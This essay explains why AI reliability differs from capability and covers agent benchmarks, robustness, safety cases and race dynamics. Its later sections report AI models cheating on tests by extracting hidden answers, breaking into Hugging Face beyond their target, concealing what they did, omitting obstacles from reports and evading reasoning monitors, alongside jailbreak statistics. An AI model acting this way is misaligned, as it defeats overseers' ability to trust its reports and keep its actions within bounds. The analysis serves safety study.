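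The backup must also work from anywhere in the region, whatever made the main controller fail. Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the active one, so the same number disabled both. Physical damage can also shrink the region. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) warn that the original design may stop working when damage changes how the machine responds. If damage halved the cart's greatest acceleration in the pendulum example, the recoverable limit would fall from 11.7 to 5.8 degrees, and a handover at 8.3 degrees would come too late.

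Wang and colleagues add a second monitor, which estimates how far the machine has departed from its expected behaviour and triggers the switch if the difference is too large. They also use a backup that tolerates some damage. Their proof assumes that the sensors and motors still work and that engineers know how bad the damage can get, so it would not cover an accident like Air France 447.

The time available for switching depends on the machine. A slow chemical process may leave an operator minutes to step in. If the pendulum's cart accelerates at full power in the wrong direction, even a perfectly upright rod can't be saved after about 0.22 seconds, which is too little time for a person to act as the backup. The simple controller can't recover the system if the switch comes too late. Switching earlier is safer, but it limits the complex controller more and sacrifices some of the performance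 that justified buying it.

Sha requires engineers to verify that the complex controller can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching logic, and that the simple controller always gets enough computer time to act. Foo adds that developers should still build the complex controller to rigorous standards. If they are less careful because the simple controller is there as a backup, it will have to take over more often, and each takeover is another chance for it to fail.

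Simplex cannot help when the complex controller's extra capability depends on entering situations that the simple backup controller cannot handle. A racing drone might save time by diving through a gap at an angle from which its backup could not recover. Its owner can forbid the dive and accept a slower time, or allow it and rely on the complex controller alone.

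## Measuring reliability and capability separately in AI

Someone who relies on a complex controller without a backup needs to know how often it will fail. The usual test results for AI agents don't give that figure. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools such as web browsers and databases. Developers usually report the average share of tasks it completes on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that this average measures capability. It doesn't give the probability that the agent will keep working correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it.

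### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

Suppose an airline tests two AI customer-service agents on ten kinds of request, and both succeed 60% of the time. Agent A always handles six kinds correctly and always fails on the other four, so the airline can use it by sending those four to a person. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every kind. It can give two customers in identical circumstances different answers about a refund, and the airline can't tell in advance which requests to send to a person.

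Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, have a measure for this difference, which they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

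An agent's score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where p is its success rate on a task. Agent A always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four, so p is either 1 or 0 and its score is 1. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so its score is 0.2², or 0.04.

The difference becomes obvious when each agent attempts the same task five times. Agent B has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8% chance of succeeding every time. Agent A succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest. Agent B could be the better choice for someone who wants five drafts and will pick the best, but it is a poor choice for anyone who acts on each answer.

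The consistency score can mislead people who read it without the accuracy. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, and one that succeeds once in ten attempts at every task scores 0.64. If developers raised the second agent's success rate to six in ten on every task, its score would drop to 0.04, although the agent would be more useful.

Running each task only a few times also makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. With K runs per task, the measured score averages (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. With five runs, Agent B's measured score averages about 0.23 instead of 0.04, because the agent will sometimes get the same result all five times by chance.

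### Small errors over many steps

An agent that makes a mistake in only 1% of its steps can still fail most long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Even for a 69-step task, the chance is only about 50%. To finish 100-step tasks 99% of the time, the agent would have to make a mistake in only about one step in 10,000.

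Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. If the agent fixed nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of harmful ones would fall to 0.1% per step and the chance of finishing would rise to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI-testing organisation METR, found that newer models handle longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to their mistakes, but also because they reason and use tools better.

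The 37% figure also holds only if mistakes are independent. If they all occur in the hardest tenth of tasks, where the agent goes wrong in 10% of its steps, the average is still 1% per step, but the agent finishes about 90% of its tasks. Clustered mistakes do more damage when one agent is supposed to check another. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, as separately written programs also do.

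### Twelve measures on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries judge reliability, and found four recurring dimensions, which they divided into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
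| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident on tasks it gets right (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

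Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A code-reviewing agent that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it says it is 70% sure about every review, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which reviews to check. If it also discriminates well, and is 90% sure about its correct reviews and 30% sure about its wrong ones, a person can concentrate on the wrong ones.

These measures don't produce a failure rate like those for engines or reactors. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such a rate needs an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions, and argue that AI agents do not yet have any of these. Pan and colleagues want developers to supply all three. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if its reasoning was invalid, and would count an agent's request for help from a person as a success if the agent recognised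 that it lacked support for an answer.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

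Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the developer allowed it. To test robustness, the researchers had another model reword each request five ways, made 20% of tool calls go wrong, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check.

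### Small gains in consistency, larger gains in safety

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench's customer service tasks but hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended web research tasks, perhaps because customer service follows a narrower set of procedures.

Consistency was low for every model. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or, in some of the newest models, got worse. On open-ended tasks, then, a recent model's confidence may roughly match how often it is right without showing which of its answers are wrong.

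Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some of them lost accuracy when a user reworded a request, and the losses were greater on GAIA. An agent that misreads a research question can spend the rest of the task searching for the wrong thing, whereas an agent handling a customer's request has only a few actions to choose from.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. But low accuracy can also raise the consistency score, as in the example of the agent that succeeds once in ten attempts. The paper gives this as the likely reason some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. The consistency of smaller models is therefore weak evidence that a buyer who wants reliability should choose one.

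The safety results favour the capable models more clearly. The most capable model from each company had the best record of following the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

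A safety score calculated as one minus the violation rate times the average severity can hide the difference between rare, severe violations and frequent, minor ones. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, always at the maximum severity of 1, scores 0.98, and so does an agent that breaks a rule in 8% of tasks, always at the minimum severity of 0.25. The paper that uses this score cites Kaplan and Garrick for the approach, but they called "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. A buyer worried about catastrophe should look at the number of severe violations instead.

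The overall gain is small partly because of what goes into the average. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models and could rise little, and the average excludes safety, which improved a good deal. The stronger finding is that models have hardly improved at doing the same task the same way twice or, on open-ended work, at recognising which answers are wrong.

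The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The two benchmarks cover only a narrow sample of what agents do, and the researchers ran each one with a single set of supporting software. A language model's judgements about safety can be wrong. With the randomness setting at zero, agents may seem more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and even if none included a severe violation, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as one in 43. The measures also don't show whether an agent is reliably pursuing an aim its user never intended.

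Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint of the paper calculated outcome consistency, so anyone quoting the consistency figures should use the published version.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do. Critics could still say that developers should just make agents more capable and expect reliability to follow, because an agent that is always right is also consistent and can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would be true of a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the models improve.

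High accuracy guarantees high consistency only when accuracy is close to perfect. Under the consistency formula, the lowest possible consistency for an average accuracy a is (2a − 1)², which occurs when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%.

The objection is stronger for an owner with one fixed job for the system. Researchers can always write a harder benchmark, but an airline's refund requests don't get harder every year. If accuracy on those requests approaches 100%, consistency must rise too. Yet an agent that is 99% accurate still fails once in 100 tasks, and if one failure could be catastrophic, the owner needs to know what happens when it fails. High accuracy on a test also doesn't show that the agent can handle requests worded differently or data in a new format.

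How much reliability matters depends on what the agent may do without permission. A programmer who reads every suggestion can benefit from a coding assistant that is right 90% of the time. The same assistant would be unacceptable if it acted alone and its failures were unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent out of a restricted trial. This would be sensible, although developers could train their agents to score well on the measures without making them more dependable in other ways.

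### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

Much of the public discussion of AI progress uses a measure that includes a success rate in its definition. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which it should succeed with a given probability. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success on software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and then fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

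P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives the 50% figure, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% figure from METR's chart.

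| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | 4 |

The GPT-5 figures come from an older set of tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The 16-hour figure is better read as a minimum, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test Mythos at that level. METR had the same difficulty with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

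If agents had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, as in the 100-step example, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The ratios for both models are higher, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for them and some long ones are easy. A 50% horizon also can't distinguish Agent A from Agent B, because a model could solve half the tasks of that length every time or all of them half the time.

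Marcus objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. The fitted curve can be used to estimate horizons at those levels, but nobody should trust the results. For GPT-5, it gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. For Mythos, with the figures in the table, it gives about 10 minutes. If the true 50% horizon for Mythos were 32 hours and the 80% horizon were still 4 hours, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall to about 2 minutes. Mythos would then have a better score at 50% but a worse estimate at 99%, the level that matters more for safety.

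More capable models are still much more reliable at tasks of a fixed length. GPT-5 fails about 20% of the time on a task that takes a person 25 minutes, while the curve for Mythos implies a failure rate of about 2.5%. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' results, because a model can fail less often and still fail unpredictably. An owner can therefore gain a lot of reliability by using a more capable model for the same job, but can lose that gain by giving the model longer tasks.

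METR's figures may also overstate how well AI systems do ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones to point out that a computer can score all of METR's tasks automatically and that very few of them penalise mistakes heavily. The tasks are therefore especially unlike work in which one mistake could cause a catastrophe.

Naam uses data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons for real work. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Both are far below the 4 hours on METR's chart. However, the tasks are different, and a specialist at one of these companies may do a job much faster than the programmers METR timed, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured badly.

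Even so, the companies' agents are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates again varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, but only 35% when launching it.

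An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts. Scoring them as successes makes the model look more capable and more reliable, even though a user could not rely on it to do what they asked.

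*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, with new tests that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

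In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar gap at the research group Epoch AI. She tested six models on the group's own work, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and none met its standard for an employee. Both results show that a buyer can't assume a model's success rate on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to work that needs judgement, though neither measures consistency.

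### Whether resistance to attack costs accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested accidents and ordinary variation, but not deliberate attacks. Researchers have studied such attacks most thoroughly in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can make a classifier more resistant by training it on these altered images, but early classifiers trained this way did worse on ordinary images. Researchers have disagreed about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

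In 2018 Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it can be. Their proof uses an invented data set. One feature of each image matches the correct label with probability p, and small changes can't alter it. Many other features are only faintly related to the label, but together they predict it almost perfectly. An attacker can nudge all the faint features towards the wrong label at once. A classifier that makes errors on a share δ of ordinary images can then be right on at most

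δ × p / (1 − p)

of the attacked ones. If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack. One that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right whether or not anyone attacks it, so it gives up four points of accuracy in exchange for a large gain in resistance.

In their 2019 paper *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues separated ordinary errors from cases in which the classifier is right but a small change to the image would make it wrong. Their training method lets developers adjust the trade-off by choosing how much weight to give the second kind. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one setting gave 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.1% on images altered to fool the classifier, while another gave 84.9% and 56.6%.

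In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that real images don't force a choice between accuracy and resistance to attack. They measured how far apart images of different classes are. If each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel, while a typical attack changes no pixel by more than about 0.03. This gap leaves room for a classifier that is both accurate and resistant. They concluded that the tradeoff comes from existing training methods, which either don't keep the classifier's output stable enough under small changes to an image or don't carry that stability over to new images.

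The 2018 proof and the 2020 measurements can both be right, because the proof holds for data in which the only feature that survives an attack is an imperfect one, and the measurements suggest that common image collections are not like that. But Yang and colleagues showed only that a better classifier exists, not how to train one, which is much harder.

Later work gives some support to their explanation. *Double Visual Defense*, published in 2025, describes an image-and-text model trained from the start to resist attacks, using a very large collection of web data. It resisted attacks better than earlier models with such training and was better at recognising images it had not been trained to classify. More data and a better method therefore improved both qualities. Because the comparison was with other attack-resistant models, it doesn't show that resistance no longer reduces capability.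 A buyer still has to compare a resistant model with the best ordinary one and decide how likely an attack is.

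## Whether choosing the more reliable AI lowers catastrophic risk

An AI could cause a catastrophe in three ways. It could fail erratically, for example by misreading one alarm in a thousand and shutting down the wrong part of a power grid. It could work steadily towards an aim its developers never intended. Or someone could use it to do harm. Greater reliability makes erratic failures rarer, but it can make the other two dangers worse.

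### What reliability does to each danger

Suppose an AI agent has acquired a harmful aim and must get all 20 steps of a plan right to achieve it. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds about 12% of the time, but at 99% it succeeds about 82% of the time. The less reliable agent will probably make a mistake before it finishes, and someone may notice. The same arithmetic applies to a criminal who uses an AI to carry out a 20-step attack.

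A shared aim is also more dangerous than scattered mistakes when many copies of a model run at once. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1% chance of going wrong on a given day, about ten will go wrong, and the chance that a hundred will is negligible. If the copies share a wrong aim that the same event would trigger, there might instead be a 1% chance that all 1,000 go wrong together. The average number of failures is the same, but only the second case is likely to overwhelm the people in charge. Independent random errors would not have made hundreds of OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as they did during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026.

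A reliable system does what its specification requires, and the specification can forbid harmful acts. Reliability therefore helps against all three dangers if the specification is complete and the tests check all of it. But most tests of AI agents count finished tasks, and an agent can finish more tasks without getting better at respecting limits.

Reliable refusals help against misuse. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give forbidden help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also reports that Astra acts more safely when someone asks it, as an agent, to help commit fraud or plan violence. But a persistent attacker can get past a high refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI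 therefore adds other layers, such as programs that scan for abuse.

The share of requests that got through fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, but added capability would cancel that gain if it made each successful request more than five times as harmful.

### Systematic and random errors

To judge how much reliability would help, it is useful to know whether a model's errors are random or all point the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two with a method from statistics. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors, and ignoring noise in the data,

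average error = bias² + variance

The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 100.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| 92 or 112, equally often | 4 | 100 | 0.96 |

The model in the last row has about a quarter of the error of the model in the first row, but nearly all of its error is random, so a better model can be more incoherent. The paper mainly uses a version of this sum for models that assign probabilities to possible answers. In traditional statistics, researchers estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Here they give one trained model the same task repeatedly, varying the examples in its instructions and the random choices it makes as it writes.

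*The Hot Mess of AI* found that more of models' error was random when they reasoned and acted for longer. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper suggests that future AI failures may therefore look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, greater reliability would be more valuable because it would reduce the more common kind of failure.

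Even if only a small share of a model's error is systematic, that share could account for most of the catastrophic risk, because systematic error, or bias, can add up over many steps and many copies. Averaging the answers of several copies reduces variance but not bias. Bias doesn't prove that a model has a hidden aim, since always misreading a date format is also bias. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would show neither bias nor variance until someone used it for real work.

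### Which engineering practices carry over

Engineers building something that must work the first time, such as a spacecraft instrument, start by specifying exactly what it must do in every situation that matters. They understand the device well enough to predict its behaviour quantitatively. They then check those predictions against many kinds of test, so that any mismatch reveals something they did not know.

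AI safety researchers disagree about whether choosing reliability over capability can work for a general AI, meaning one that could do almost any job a person can. Developers already write long documents on how a model should respond to requests such as medical questions or requests for weapons, and these documents grow as the models improve. Optimists expect them to develop into proper engineering specifications. Sceptics reply that the owner of a general AI wants it to do things nobody has thought of yet. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must report and how accurate it must be, but nobody can write down in advance what the founder of a new kind of business should do each morning.

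One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. This shortens the document, but the other practices are still missing, because nobody understands a large model well enough to predict from its internals whether it will obey the law in an unfamiliar situation. Another answer is that AI improves gradually, so developers can find the faults of each version while the stakes are low. That works if the next version faces similar conditions, but it would not work for the first AI that could seize power irreversibly, because developers cannot safely test it by giving it a real chance to do so.

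A more modest proposal is to make narrow parts of the system very reliable, such as making a single response from a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Sceptics accept that this may be possible but argue that reliability in known conditions doesn't guarantee robustness in new ones. Ariane 4's software worked reliably on that rocket but failed when it was reused on Ariane 5. Language models seem to have the same weakness, since people keep finding unusual inputs that get around their training.

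Much of this disagreement is about how general the system will be. High-reliability practices suit an AI that reads scans or routes calls, because its owners can say what it should do and keep it within tested conditions. They are poorly suited to an AI that runs a company. This difference supports limiting what an AI does more than it supports choosing whichever general AI scores highest on reliability tests.

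### What an AI safety case can borrow

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build one in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. They start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into claims about its parts and operating conditions, and support each with evidence such as test results or formal proofs. To find hazards, they use methods such as fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Once regulators accept the case, it remains largely valid until the design changes.

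Some engineering safety checks transfer directly to AI systems. Suppose an airline claims that its AI refund agent can't pay out more than $500. If the payment system enforces that limit, engineers can check it much as they would a relief valve, without understanding the model. The claim that the agent will never mislead a customer is much harder to support, because it depends on the model's behaviour.

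Lee and colleagues identify three assumptions that AI breaks:

- **Engineers know what the system can do before they build it.** Developers train a large model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover its abilities afterwards. A list of hazards can therefore be out of date as soon as someone finds a new way to prompt the model.
- **Testers know the right answer.** For many tasks there isn't an agreed one, so developers argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Often nobody ever certified those either.
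- **The approved version stays the same.** A company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice.

Lee and colleagues accept that older safety cases already dealt with probabilities, human operators and conditions that gradually change, so they differ less from AI safety cases than this contrast suggests. The difference is greatest when a developer argues that a model is harmless because it can't do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. That claim may be false of a more capable successor, and the developer then has to argue that safeguards will stop the model or that it won't try.

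Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for safety cases and would keep updating each case with test results and data from use. This makes gaps easier to see, but it can't supply missing evidence. Their example is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake is costly but not catastrophic. For an AI that could cause a catastrophe, a safety case is currently most convincing when it relies on hard limits outside the model, and those limits usually reduce what the model can do.

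### Giving up agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a more drastic limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would consider several theories and express its uncertainty instead of confidently committing to one.

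Bengio and colleagues want to use it for research and as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that was too high. Suppose its leading theory, with a weight of 95%, predicts no harm, and a rival theory with a weight of 5% gives a 20% chance of harm. The estimate is then

(0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.01

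or 1%. A guardrail with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would block the action, while one that trusted only the leading theory would allow it. The sum has the same form as the one for a new system with a possible hidden fault.

The Scientist AI proposal mainly addresses the risk that an AI will persistently pursue a wrong goal, since a system without goals can't pursue one. It does less to prevent misuse, because an accurate answer to a chemistry question can help a poisoner as well as a doctor. Someone could also make an agent out of the Scientist AI by connecting it to a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Nobody has yet shown that developers can train a highly capable model that has no goals. The Scientist AI's owners would need strict access controls and evidence about how it behaves under pressure.

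An objection from the opposite direction is that the world needs capable agents to defend itself against other dangers. If attackers use AI agents that break into computers within minutes, a system that writes careful explanations for a human engineer may be too slow. As in the earlier comparison of expected harm, a riskier system can be worth having if it prevents enough outside harm. The objection is stronger for stopping an attack in progress, which takes speed, than for designing a vaccine, which takes understanding that a Scientist AI could provide and leaves time for people to act.

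Defenders don't need everyone to have the most capable agent. OpenAI, for example, plans to offer a version of its newest model that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. Restricting access keeps some of the defensive benefit and makes misuse harder, but it doesn't correct a wrong aim in the model itself.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

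The model was otherwise an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better, handled complex jobs alone and gave up less easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when a task gets hard. An agent that persists will finish more tasks, and so seem more reliable on an ordinary test, but it may also try to get around restrictions. This is a plausible explanation of what went wrong, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

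After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. By the rule of three, even 100 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of 3%. Its successor, GPT-6.1, then had trouble staying within its authorisation, which is good evidence that a safety result for one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

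OpenAI went ahead with GPT-6.1 Sol, a less capable model, and kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and had only recently resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI said the pause was separate from the shelved release.

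GPT-6.2 is more capable, but the evidence that it is safer is mixed. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much of the GPT-6.1 problem OpenAI fixed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, both of which make good test results less reassuring.

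Choosing Sol over Astra would sacrifice little performance on some work. On one coding test, Sol scored within half a percentage point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "High" threshold for the ability to improve AI systems and that Sol had not, so choosing Sol would avoid one possible danger. But both models reached "Critical", OpenAI's top level, for cybersecurity, and both had the reporting problem, so choosing Sol would not avoid those two dangers.

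Astra is also far less consistent than engineers expect critical equipment to be. OpenAI says that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts on a test about real spreadsheets and reports.

The decision shows that a leading developer will delay a more capable product because of its behaviour, even with a rival close behind. It is weaker evidence that the delay lowered catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how GPT-6.1 would have behaved in public use. The company could also still learn from the model internally, and it hoped to reuse the base model. Customers had a more capable model seven weeks later, so the choice was more like a short delay than a lasting preference for the more reliable system.

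### A model of a race

When developers compete, even a short delay can be a serious disadvantage. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

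A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the rival gets (1 − e) × s. The rival could win instead by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would then be its payoff. It has a reason to do this whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, or in other words whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The safest level at which the leader can still win is therefore

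s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can afford complete safety. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the top two, and so more danger. Information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is barely ahead or barely behind has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know where it stands. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% if both teams know both capabilities. If neither knows even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance is 50%.

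The model assumes that one winner takes everything, that a team knows how safe its AI is, that greater safety always slows development, and that nobody gets a warning from a smaller accident first. Real developers release many AI systems and learn from accidents, and customers may avoid a product they don't trust, so the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The link between a narrow lead and weak safety is more believable, because it depends only on safety taking time and losing the race mattering.

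In this model, it helps if safety slows developers down less. If a new technique halved the speed lost for each unit of safety, the leader could have twice as much safety for the same loss of speed. In later work by Robert Trager and colleagues on the trade-off between safety and performance, developers can instead use such a gain to raise performance. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of disaster, and a new technique halves the risk at every level of performance. The company can keep the same performance and halve its risk, or raise performance until the risk is back at 1%. If a rival raises performance, the company may feel that it has to follow, which is another case of risk compensation, this time motivated by competition. If the extra performance is valuable enough, the company may even accept a risk above 1%.

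### Whether one developer's restraint can last

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

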